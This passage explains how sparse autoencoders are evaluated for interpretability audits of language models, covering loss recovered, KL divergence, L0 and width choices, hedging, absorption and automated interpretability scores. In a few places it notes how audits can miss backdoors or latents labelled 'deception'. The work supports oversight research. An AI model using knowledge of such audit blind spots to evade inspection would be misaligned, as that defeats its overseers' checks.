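Even a carefully calculated explained variance doesn't show whether the model can still do its job with the reconstruction. To measure that, an evaluator replaces x with x̂, lets the later layers run as usual and looks at the model's loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Writing L for the original model's loss, L_SAE for the loss with the reconstruction and L_del for the loss after deleting the activation:

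loss gap = L_SAE − L

loss recovered = (L_del − L_SAE) / (L_del − L)

The model's loss can change a lot while explained variance changes little. In the research log on Pythia, five times as much training raised one SAE's explained variance only from 81% to 86%, but the increase in the model's loss caused by the reconstruction fell from 66% to 33%.

The loss gap is hard to judge alone, since few people know whether a rise of 0.1 is large. Loss recovered turns it into a percentage, but the percentage depends heavily on the comparison point, which is usually the model with the activation set to zero. Suppose the model's loss is 2, rising to 3 with the SAE and to 13 with the activation set to zero. Loss recovered is then 10/11, or 91%. If the evaluator instead replaced the activation with its mean, and the loss rose only to 6, the same SAE would score 75%. The score in the Pythia log, 1 − (L_SAE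 − L)/L, would be 50%. It is labeled "CE_rec", for cross-entropy recovered, and the log includes a warning not to compare it with the usual loss recovered.

Results from Gupte and colleagues show the effect in a real model. Both SAEs in the table are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and have between 80 and 90 active latents per token.

| Score | SAE on residual stream | SAE on attention output |
|---|---|---|
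| Explained variance | 86.7% | 80.2% |
| Loss gap | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| KL divergence | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| Loss after deletion | 12.44 | 3.17 |
| Loss recovered | 98.8% | 86.2% |

The residual stream SAE raised the loss about 20 times as much as the attention SAE, but it scored better on loss recovered. Deleting the residual stream halfway through the model removes everything the earlier layers have computed. This raises the loss to 12.44, about what the model would get by guessing uniformly among its roughly 256,000 tokens, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Deleting one layer's attention output raises the loss by only 0.04, because the stream still contains the output of all the other layers. The attention SAE's small increase in loss is therefore a larger share of the increase caused by deletion.

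When the possible damage is this small, rounding can determine the score. Gupte and colleagues also evaluated three other SAEs on the attention output. The losses reported for these are all multiples of 1/64 to within rounding, which suggests a low-precision number format. Deletion raised the loss by 3/64, so an SAE that did less damage than deletion could score only 33%, 67% or 100%. Two of the three SAEs scored 100%, although the KL divergence shows that they changed the model's predictions.

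### Loss as equivalent training compute

Gao and colleagues argue against loss recovered for the residual stream because an SAE that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can still score highly. They suggest asking how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE in place. If C(L) is the compute at which similar models reach loss L:

compute equivalent = C(L_SAE) / C(L)

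"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" (2024) tested an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions avoided 98.2% of the loss increase caused by setting those activations to zero. But the remaining increase raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

These two figures are compatible because a language model's loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, and similar models trained with a fraction c of its compute have a loss of 2 × c^(−0.05). A model with a tenth of the compute then has a loss of 2.24. If deletion gives a loss of 13, an SAE that raises the loss from 2 to 2.24 has recovered 98%, much like the one for GPT-4. The SAE from the earlier example, with a loss of 3, recovered 91%, but its loss matches that of a model trained with about 0.03% of the original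 compute. Real curves flatten as they approach the limit set by the unpredictability of the text itself, so the numbers would differ.

The compute equivalent gives a better sense of scale than loss recovered, and it doesn't rely on a comparison with a deleted activation. However, it requires a curve of loss against compute from many models with similar designs and training data. The company that built the model may have one, but an outside auditor usually won't. The equivalence is also loose, because two models with the same average loss can have different abilities. A model with 10% of GPT-4's compute would be somewhat worse at many things, whereas GPT-4 with an SAE might keep most abilities intact and lose a few completely.

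### Changes that the loss can hide

The loss uses only the probability of the token that comes next in the test text. Suppose a model gives 50% to "The", 40% to "Sorry" and 10% to "Sure". With the reconstruction in place, "Sorry" falls to 10% and "Sure" rises to 40%. If the next token is "The", the loss doesn't change. An auditor who wants to know when the model refuses requests would care a lot about this shift.

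Changes can also cancel out across tokens. If the reconstruction halves the probability of the correct token in one place and doubles it in another, the average loss gap is zero. The KL divergence avoids both problems by comparing the whole distributions. With P(v) for the original probability of token v and Q(v) for its probability after replacement:

KL divergence = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

This measure is 0.42 for the refusal example. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is never negative, so changes on different tokens add up instead of cancelling.

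The expected loss gap equals the KL divergence when the test text is sampled from the original model, with each next token v drawn with probability P(v). The two should therefore be close on ordinary text that the model predicts well, and they are in the table. They can differ more when the model's predictions don't match the test text, for example when an auditor evaluates a chat assistant on web pages. In that case, KL divergence is the safer choice, or the auditor can measure the loss on the assistant's own answers.

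KL divergence can understate changes to unlikely tokens, because it weights each token by its original probability. If the reconstruction lowers the probability of a dangerous word from 0.1% to 0.01%, the KL divergence for that token position may rise by only about 0.001. SAEBench also reports a KL score relative to deletion, 1 − KL_SAE/KL_del, which has the same weakness as loss recovered. The residual stream SAE scores 98.9% on it and the attention SAE 85.2%, although the residual stream SAE again does more damage.

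A simpler score is top-token agreement, the share of positions where the model's most likely next token stays the same:

top-token agreement = (1/N) Σₙ 1[argmax Pₙ = argmax Qₙ]

The bracket equals 1 if the two top tokens match and 0 otherwise. This score is easy to explain to a regulator, and it suits a model that always writes its most likely token. But it depends only on the top token, so the refusal example counts as full agreement. A fall in the top token's probability from 90% to 51% also counts as agreement, while a trivial fall from 51% to 49% counts as disagreement if a close second candidate overtakes it.

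A further limitation of all the output scores is that the later layers might compute the same prediction from x̂ in a different way. An explanation based on the latents would then describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform.

### Whether every difference matters

There is a reasonable case against requiring an SAE to preserve the whole output distribution as closely as possible. A language model's predictions contain much detail, such as half-memorised phrases and slight preferences between synonyms, and an explanation that covered all of it would be too long to use. In a comment on another researcher's proposal, Heimersheim accepts explaining a network only down to a chosen level of loss. One might explain GPT-2 at a loss of 3.0 instead of 2.9, or explain 95% of its accuracy on a particular task. Heimersheim also likes the idea of expressing the level in terms of compute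 or model size.

This works well when the auditor wants to explain a common behaviour and can check that the behaviour survives the replacement. An SAE with a poor KL divergence could be adequate for explaining how a model does arithmetic if the model still gets its sums right with the replacement in place. This approach works badly for ruling out rare behaviour, because a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) may contribute almost nothing to the average loss. Choosing a level of loss doesn't determine which abilities the explanation leaves out, so the auditor would have to test the behaviour in question on prompts specific to it, using KL divergence or the probability of the relevant answer.

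### What an auditor must record

Gupte and colleagues ran all their Gemma evaluations on the same layer of the same model, but the loss without any reconstruction is 5.06 for one SAE and about 3.12 for the others. They do not explain the difference. It could come from the data, the excluded tokens or the version of the model. Each would change how a reader should interpret the score, so it is important to record these details.

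Another evaluator needs at least the six items below to reproduce a score. The examples are the settings Karvonen and colleagues give for loss recovered in SAEBench. The hook point is the place in the network where the evaluator reads and replaces the activation.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Formula | (L_del − L_SAE) / (L_del − L) |
| Data | 3,200 sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages |
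| Context length | 128 tokens |
| Token exclusions | Markers for the start and end of a text, and padding |
| Hook point | Residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B |
| Comparison point | Activation set to zero |

Karvonen and colleagues exclude the special tokens because some SAEs never saw them in training. Context length also matters, even when an evaluator copies a standard setting. SAEBench's own SAEs were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, eight times as long as its test texts. Gao and colleagues trained on texts of 64 tokens and found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, so a score on short texts probably overstates fidelity on the long transcripts that auditors often have to examine.

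The record should also state whether the reconstruction replaces the activation on every token or on one token at a time. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, an older study of GPT-2 small, tests both to see whether errors build up across a text. Sample size and random seed also matter. With the 200 sequences used in the Pythia log, the 95% interval for one SAE's rise in loss ran from 53% to 83%. Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that several SAEBench metrics vary more between random seeds on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

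Finally, the auditor should publish L, L_SAE and L_del, with enough decimal places to show small gaps. Readers need these values, not just a percentage, to calculate the loss gap and loss recovered, and to work out the compute equivalent if they have a suitable scaling curve.

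## Choosing sparsity and dictionary width

An SAE's developer has to choose its L0 and dictionary width, and both choices affect every fidelity score. An SAE usually reconstructs better if more latents can be active on each token, or if its dictionary contains more latents. An audit rule that limits reconstruction error therefore limits these choices too, and a developer can sometimes meet it in ways that make the latents less meaningful.

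### Comparing SAEs by error and L0

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. They train several SAEs of each design on the same activations, at the same width but different sparsities. Each SAE is one point, and the points for each design form a curve along which error falls as L0 rises. If one design's curve lies below another's, researchers usually conclude that the design with the lower curve is better.

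Gao and colleagues used plots like this to argue for TopK. At a width of 32,768, TopK had lower error than ReLU at the same L0 and roughly matched Gated SAEs. When they plotted the loss gap instead of the error, on GPT-2 small at a width of 131,072, TopK beat Gated SAEs as well.

Many papers compare designs at a single L0. *ClasSAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE whose latents line up with class labels, uses a target L0 of about 380. The last column gives the share of latents active on at least one validation example.

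| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 383 | 98.6% | 58% |
| BatchTopK | 381 | 97.3% | 71% |
| TopK | 380 | 97.0% | 46% |
| Matryoshka | 381 | 96.8% | 38% |
| ClasSAE | 380 | 93.4% | 100% |
| Standard | 346 | 89.9% | 67% |
| Top-AFA | 1,184 | 99.1% | 66% |

Top-AFA sets its own L0 and had about three times as many active latents as the others in the table, so the paper reasonably leaves it out of the ranking. But only Top-AFA would have passed a rule that required 99% explained variance and ignored L0.

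Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across dictionary widths, because a wider dictionary can pass more information through the same number of active latents. With 32 active latents, the choice of which ones are active can carry about 360 bits in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million. The wider SAE could have a lower error for that reason alone.

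### The scaling law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the error from both choices together. For SAEs that they trained to convergence on one layer of GPT-4, with n latents in the dictionary and k active on each token, the normalised error (one minus explained variance) is:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary width n grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so widening the dictionary cannot bring the error below it.

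For a dictionary of 16.8 million latents with 32 active, ln n is 16.64 and ln k is 3.47. The first exponent is −0.50 + 0.90 − 0.28 − 2.42 = −2.30, which gives an error of 0.10. The second is −1.32 − 0.29 = −1.61, which gives a floor of 0.20. The table shows the same calculation for 128 and 512 active latents. Its last column gives the width at which, according to the formula, the total error would fall to 0.22.

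| Active latents | Reducible error | Floor | Total error | Width for an error of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | about 245 billion |
| 128 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 | about 48 million |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 | about 1.1 million |

The floor makes up two thirds of the error with 32 active latents and more than four fifths with 512. Doubling the dictionary width removes only about 11% of the error above the floor with 32 active latents and about 18% with 512.

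Suppose an audit rule limited the normalised error to 0.22. A developer who wanted only 32 active latents per token, to keep the description short, would need a dictionary of hundreds of billions of latents, whereas one who accepted 512 would need about a million. If the limit were 0.15, no width would be enough at any L0 in the table, because all three error floors are above 0.15. The developer would need at least 890 active latents. For a limit of 0.10, the formula gives about 105,000, but this figure is meaningless because the law only holds when the number of active latents is small compared with the dimension of the activation. A fixed error limit therefore implicitly sets a minimum L0, and a strict limit forces developers towards dense descriptions that are harder to read.

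These figures are rough. The published constants are rounded, which matters most for the very large width in the first row. The plot of the fit is centred on widths of about 10,000 to 100,000, so using the fit at 16.8 million is an extrapolation, as is the floor. When Gao and colleagues fitted error against training compute instead, they got a floor of 0.09, lower than the joint law gives for any L0 in the table. They had not expected a floor, but including one made their fits much better.

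The constants also come from only one layer of one model, and larger models need wider dictionaries for the same error. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to 844 public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models and found that the benefit of extra width differs between layers. They could not estimate an error floor at most layers, which had SAEs of only two widths. Two widths are not enough to distinguish a curve that is levelling off from one that is falling slowly. To tell whether a wider dictionary would help, an auditor needs SAEs of at least three widths.

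### A perfect score that explains nothing

If only error and L0 mattered, the ideal SAE would be the infinitely wide lookup table that Gao and colleagues imagined. A two-dimensional example shows how widening a dictionary brings it closer to that table. Suppose every activation mixes two features, French text and legal language, which have perpendicular directions, and all directions between the two are equally common. The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. If only one latent can be active at a time, this dictionary loses an average of 18% of the activation's squared length. Ten latents spread evenly between the two directions reduce the average loss to 0.2%, and 100 reduce it to 0.002%, still with only one active. But each latent now represents a particular ratio of French to legal language, and none represents either feature alone.

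Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the number of latents needed to cover every direction grows exponentially with the dimension, so no real SAE gets close to being infinitely wide. For one active latent, the scaling law gives an error floor of 0.27 at any width, but an infinitely wide SAE has no error, so the law must fail at extreme widths. The floor is best understood as the error that remains at widths people could plausibly train.

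A low error doesn't distinguish between dictionaries, and it can also leave the reading of a single dictionary ambiguous. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that some dictionaries allow two different sets of k latents to meet the same error bound on the same activations, a result long known in sparse coding. The two sets share all but two of their latents. This could happen if two pairs of latents lie in the same plane, because the SAE can then describe any activation in that plane with either pair. An auditor could read "French" and "legal" from one pair and something quite different from the other.

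### Why the correct dictionary can have a higher error

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, which is the number of features actually active on an average token. Researchers tend to treat L0 as a matter of taste, but if the SAE has fewer active latents than the correct number, training leaves out some features and also changes the directions of the remaining latents.

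Their simplest case has two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE can use one latent at a time. If that latent points along A, it reconstructs A perfectly when A is alone but misses B when both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the latent instead points along 0.6A + 0.4B, scaled to length 1, the error is 0.31 when A is alone and 0.08 when both are present, for an average of about 0.15. Training will therefore favour the mixed latent.

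This calculation keeps a second latent fixed on B. An SAE that can move both latents can reduce the error to zero by using one for A alone and the other for A and B together, which leaves no latent pointing along B.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for TopK SAEs whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE has active latents, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. Some tiny change to it makes the error smaller, so starting from the correct dictionary doesn't help. They tested this by giving an SAE the correct dictionary for five features, of which two were active on average, and training it with an L0 of 1.8. When one feature tended to occur with each of the other four, the latents for those four all absorbed some of it. When it tended to occur without them, their latents absorbed a negative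 amount of it. Most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together, so a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

The larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, again with perpendicular directions. The most common feature is active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. The features are randomly correlated, and about 11 are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0. At 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 18, it learned many features correctly but mixed others. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

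They then compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with the correct dictionary, also limited to 5 active latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. On a plot of error against L0, the correct dictionary would look worse. An audit rule that required an error below 3 at this L0 would reject it and accept the trained SAE, in which every latent is wrong.

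This is a strong objection to ranking SAEs by error at a low L0, but error can still be useful. The correct dictionary has a higher error than an incorrect one only when L0 is below the true number of active features. At an L0 of 11, minimising the error recovered the correct features. However, an auditor can't tell from the error whether L0 is too low.

The toy data are also unusually clean, because the features are linear and their directions don't overlap in the main experiments. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap, the same pattern appeared with more noise. On *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic data with known features, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best, but Matryoshka SAEs did best on the measures of latent quality.

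### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

An SAE can also mix features because its dictionary is too narrow. When it has a latent for one feature but no room for a correlated feature, the latent reduces reconstruction error by including part of the missing feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe this effect in *Feature Hedging* and call it hedging.

In their toy experiments, an SAE with a single latent learned from two features. When the features were independent, the latent tracked the more common one correctly. When the second feature could occur only together with the first, and did so 20% of the time, the latent pointed about a quarter as strongly towards the second as towards the first. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because including the second feature never made the latent active more often. A stronger penalty helped when the second feature could also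 occur alone and the correlation was weak enough.

To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift as it lost that part. They measured how far the old directions shifted within the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the shift within the space spanned by 64 random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell as the dictionary grew. It was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, and was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tried.

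In a separate case they added only one latent, which responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component of this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. Before the addition, an auditor who edited the "rel" latent would also have changed some of the model's representation of style sheets.

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, where a general latent stops responding wherever a more specific latent takes over. The reconstruction term in the training loss causes hedging, while the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their inner blocks hedge more because they are in effect narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner blocks less weight in the loss, setting each block's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger block. This improved several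 benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, but did not eliminate either fault. Reconstruction error does not measure hedging or absorption, and no width is known to avoid both.

### Estimating the right L0

In the toy model, the researchers know how many features are active. For a real model they need some sign of mixing that they can read from the SAE itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the directions of the latents. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, they all point slightly towards it, and therefore slightly towards or away from each other. With dᵢ for the direction of latent i and h for the number of latents:

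c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all h(h − 1)/2 pairs of latents

If the true directions are perpendicular, a correct dictionary has a c_dec of zero. If every latent instead has a component of 0.3 along one extra shared feature, the cosine between any two latents is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so c_dec is also 0.09.

The method is to train SAEs at a range of L0s and find the L0 with the lowest c_dec. In the 50-feature model, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar result, and their L0 tended to stay near 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

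Whether L0 rises or falls during training also affects what an SAE learns. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully learned them. If a developer is unsure of the right L0, starting too high is safer than starting too low.

### Testing the method on language models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the method can only be checked indirectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept from a few latents. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, with three random seeds at each L0, and evaluated them on over 100 probing tasks.

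In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing scores peaked at about the same point. This is decent evidence that a very low L0 damages the latents, since the two measures have little in common. It is weaker evidence that 200 is the right number. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the Gemma curve was nearly flat over a long stretch that included its minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look at the bend just before c_dec jumps, whereas in the toy model they could use the minimum. The bend agrees with the probing results, but without them, choosing it over the minimum would be harder to justify.

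The best L0 also depends on the SAE's design. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents appeared to have become cleaner and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU can give each latent its own threshold, which might explain why it held up better at high L0s. If they are right, an SAE with a single shared threshold may have no L0 that suits all its latents.

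The right L0 also depends on dictionary width. When the dictionary had only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Even at that L0, hedging left the latents somewhat mixed. The estimate of 200 therefore applies to a particular width, and a wider dictionary would probably need more active latents. An audit rule that set the same L0 for every width could be wrong for some SAEs.

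A low c_dec doesn't prove that a dictionary is good either. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a dictionary of random directions would also score well. The measure is useful for comparing SAEs that differ only in their L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present it as one signal among several, more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong than for finding the best one. It also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a series of SAEs, and they trained each one on 500 million tokens. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in real ones.

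Their criticism of current practice still seems justified. They found that most SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, had an L0 below 100, but they estimate that layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B needs 200 to 250. An auditor who downloads a ready-made SAE is likely to get one with mixed latents, at least if other models resemble the two they tested.

### How recent SAEs set L0 and width

Some developers choose sparsity and width by precedent. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs that a team at Alibaba trained for the Qwen3 models, with L0 targets of 80 and 160 and, for the smallest model, widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. The team broadly followed the methods of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of SAEs, and gave no separate argument for these L0 targets. Following precedent makes the new SAEs easier to compare with older ones,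 but it doesn't show that an L0 of 80 or 160 is right for Qwen3.

In the team's results, averaged over layers, going from 80 to 160 active latents barely changed explained variance but generally reduced the loss gap, so a developer who looked only at explained variance would have seen little reason to prefer 160. Extra width did not always help. On attention outputs, the wider SAEs were less stable at preserving the model's performance, and at layer 2 they had unusually low explained variance. The team suggests that the wider dictionary split and absorbed features that the smaller one had kept whole, which is plausible but untested.

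Other developers plot error against L0 and choose the L0 value at the bend in the curve. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, trained one SAE on image patches and another on whole images. They chose 12 active latents for patches and 64 for whole images, because higher values improved reconstruction only slightly. The two SAEs explained about 91% and 95% of the variance. For a second vision model, they kept the same ratio of active latents to dictionary width, which gave 12 and 96 active latents.

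Choosing L0 at the bend is a sensible way to limit the number of active latents when the goal is a short description with adequate fidelity. The bend is little evidence that the latents are correct, because the curve measures only error, and below the true L0 an SAE can reduce its error by mixing features. The bend may also come partly from how the plot is drawn. Under the GPT-4 law, at a width of 16.8 million, each doubling of L0 from 32 to 512 removes between 10% and 13% of the remaining error, so the decline is smooth and has no natural stopping point. On a linear axis the same numbers would seem to bend, and the apparent bend would move if the plot covered a wider range of L0s.

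When labelled examples are available for concepts close to the subject of the audit, a better option is for the developer to train SAEs at several L0s and the auditor to choose the one whose latents best detect those concepts on held-out examples. Where no such labels exist, as with SAEs for models of biology or chemistry, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think c_dec may be the only practical way to tell whether L0 is too low.

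## Measuring whether latents are interpretable

Low reconstruction error doesn't show that a latent means anything, so researchers test latents separately. In some tests, a person or a language model tries to work out when a latent is active. In others, researchers edit the latent and observe what changes. A latent can pass one kind of test and fail the other, so an auditor who reads that a latent is "interpretable" needs to know how the developer tested it.

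### Human raters and intruders

The simplest test is to show a rater passages that activate a latent, with the active tokens highlighted, and ask whether the passages have anything in common. The raters in the Gated SAE study, for example, gave each latent a score from 0 to 2. Such ratings are subjective, and a rater who sees only active passages can't tell whether the same pattern often occurs when the latent is inactive.

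Intruder detection tests interpretability with a task that has a right answer. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a rater five short passages and ask for the odd one out. Four of the passages activate the latent about equally strongly, and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it. Paulo and Belrose highlight random tokens in the intruder so that the highlighting doesn't give it away. A latent's score is the share of rounds that the rater gets right, and guessing would give 20%.

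Paulo and Belrose did the human rounds themselves, on 56 latents from SAEs for a small open model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 65% of the time on average and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less accurate but ranked the latents similarly (correlation 0.85), so a language model can reasonably do most of this work.

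In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the latent, four strongly and one weakly. A language model still picked out the weak one 51% of the time. Weak and strong activations of the same latent evidently don't always mean quite the same thing, so a label based on the strongest examples may not fit a weak activation found in an audit.

### Scoring a written description

Intruder detection doesn't produce a label, and auditors usually want one. Automated interpretability scoring tests a latent together with a description that a language model has written for it. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use this procedure:

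1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, and pick 1,000 live latents at random.
2. For each latent, show a language model passages that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
3. Give a second language model, the judge, the description and 14 other passages in random order. Four of them activate the latent and ten are random.
4. Ask the judge which passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the latents.

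A judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 71%, because the ten random passages rarely activate the latent. Chanin measured a similar score, 69%, for an SAE with random weights. Chanin's average of 84% for a public SAE on Gemma 2 2B is therefore less than halfway from 71% to a perfect score.

Paulo and Belrose describe two related tests. In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with a token highlighted and decides whether the latent is active on that token. In simulation, the judge uses the description to predict how strongly the latent activates on a token. Simulation is more demanding and takes much more compute.

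### Why broad descriptions score well

Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". If a language model describes it as responding to the word "stop", the description is wrong, but it can still get a high score.

The research group EleutherAI suggests treating a description of a latent as a classifier, with a recall and a precision. Recall is the share of passages activating the latent that fit the description. Precision is the share of passages fitting the description that activate the latent. If 1,000 passages in a corpus contain "stop" and the latent is active on 100 of them and no others, the description "stop" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%.

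In a test like SAEBench's, this description would score almost 100%, because it matches all four active passages and the ten random ones are unlikely to contain "stop". The description "don't stop" is closer to the truth, but it misses "can't stop". If two of the four active passages contain "can't stop", it scores 12 out of 14, or 86%, so the worse description would get the higher score.

Gao and colleagues expect this problem to grow as dictionaries get wider and latents more specific. An evaluator could reduce it by including near misses, such as "stop the car", among the inactive passages. For an audit, an overly broad description is particularly dangerous when the latent is inactive. If a latent labelled "deception" responds only to deception in crime novels, its inactivity on a transcript of an agent at work is no evidence that the agent is honest.

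### Averages that leave out how often latents are active

SAEBench picks its latents at random, so a latent that is active on one token in 100,000 counts as much as one that is active on every tenth token. Smith and colleagues argue that this can mislead, and recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency. With fᵢ for the share of tokens on which latent i is active and sᵢ for its interpretability score:

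weighted score = Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

The denominator is the L0. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, of which 99,000 are perfectly readable but so rare that only one is active on a typical token. The other 1,000 are unreadable, and each is active on 10% of tokens, so about 100 are active at once. If readable latents score 1 and unreadable ones 0, the ordinary average is 99% and the weighted average is about 1%. An auditor reading a transcript would find almost every active latent unreadable. Smith and colleagues point out that the unreadable latents in such an SAE could account for nearly all of the reconstruction, so its fidelity could also be excellent.

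The group's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B showed a milder version of this. At every sparsity, more frequently active latents tended to be less interpretable. Average interpretability showed no clear pattern across designs, but the weighted average fell for nearly all the SAEs as L0 rose. The group then added a training penalty on very frequent latents, which removed most of them but made reconstruction slightly worse. They were unsure whether this was an improvement, because frequent latents may have meanings that nobody has worked out, or the penalty may just split each one into several equally unreadable ones.

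The weighted average is a better guide for an auditor who wants to read whole transcripts. But the latent for a rare dangerous concept would have almost no weight in that average, so an auditor looking for one should ask for the individual scores of the latents that the finding depends on.

### Sparse probing

Unlike the tests so far, which start from a latent, sparse probing starts from a concept and is used to find the latents that represent it. For French text, an evaluator collects passages in French and in other languages and averages each latent's strength over each passage. The evaluator then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the two groups, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new passages. High accuracy with k = 1 suggests that the SAE has a single latent for French.

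Many important concepts don't have a single latent that represents them. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, a classifier based on one latent couldn't fit its training examples. A classifier based on about 20 latents could, but it did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) than a classifier trained on the whole activation.

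Sparse probing can also give high scores to latents that are active too often. The classifier learns its own activation cut-off, so a latent that is weakly active on all European languages and strongly active on French could get a perfect score. An auditor who treats any activation of that latent as a sign of French would get many false positives.

### Latents that stay silent when they should be active

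Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that is active on 95% of words starting with S but inactive on an arbitrary 5%. Pressure for sparsity causes this failure, which is called absorption. If an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for "snake", both should be active on the word "snake". But if the direction of the "snake" latent also includes the "starts with S" component, the SAE can leave the general latent off and reconstruct the same activation with one fewer latent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this effect for first letters in Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

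To measure absorption in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues first train a classifier on the original activations to find the model's direction for a letter, p. They use sparse probing to find the main latents for that letter. For each word, they then calculate how much of the reconstruction along p comes from the main latents and how much from other latents:

M = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·p) over the main latents

A = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·p) over the absorbing latents

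absorption = A / (A + M)

If the main latent contributes 6 and others contribute 2, absorption is 25%. If the main latent does not activate and the "snake" latent contributes everything, absorption is 100%. Words on which the main latents account for the whole concept score 0%, and the final score is the average over words.

Absorption matters to an audit that treats an inactive latent as evidence of absence, because the cases the latent misses aren't a random sample. For example, a latent for requests about weapons might be active on 95% of such requests, with the missing 5% all about nerve agents. An auditor who tested it on a mixed set would estimate a detection rate of 95%. By the earlier formula for absence findings, an inactive latent would then lower a 10% suspicion to about 0.6%. But if the suspicion is about nerve agents, the true detection rate is zero and the suspicion should stay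 at 10%. Running more prompts about nerve agents wouldn't help, because the latent would be inactive on all of them.

An SAE can also get a good absorption score by accident. In early results, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. They suspect that the earlier ones scored well because so many of their latents were dead.

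The absorption test needs labelled examples of the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this by having a language model read 15 passages that activate a latent and write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. To check that the new passages were fair tests, people compared them with the originals without knowing where each came from. They judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

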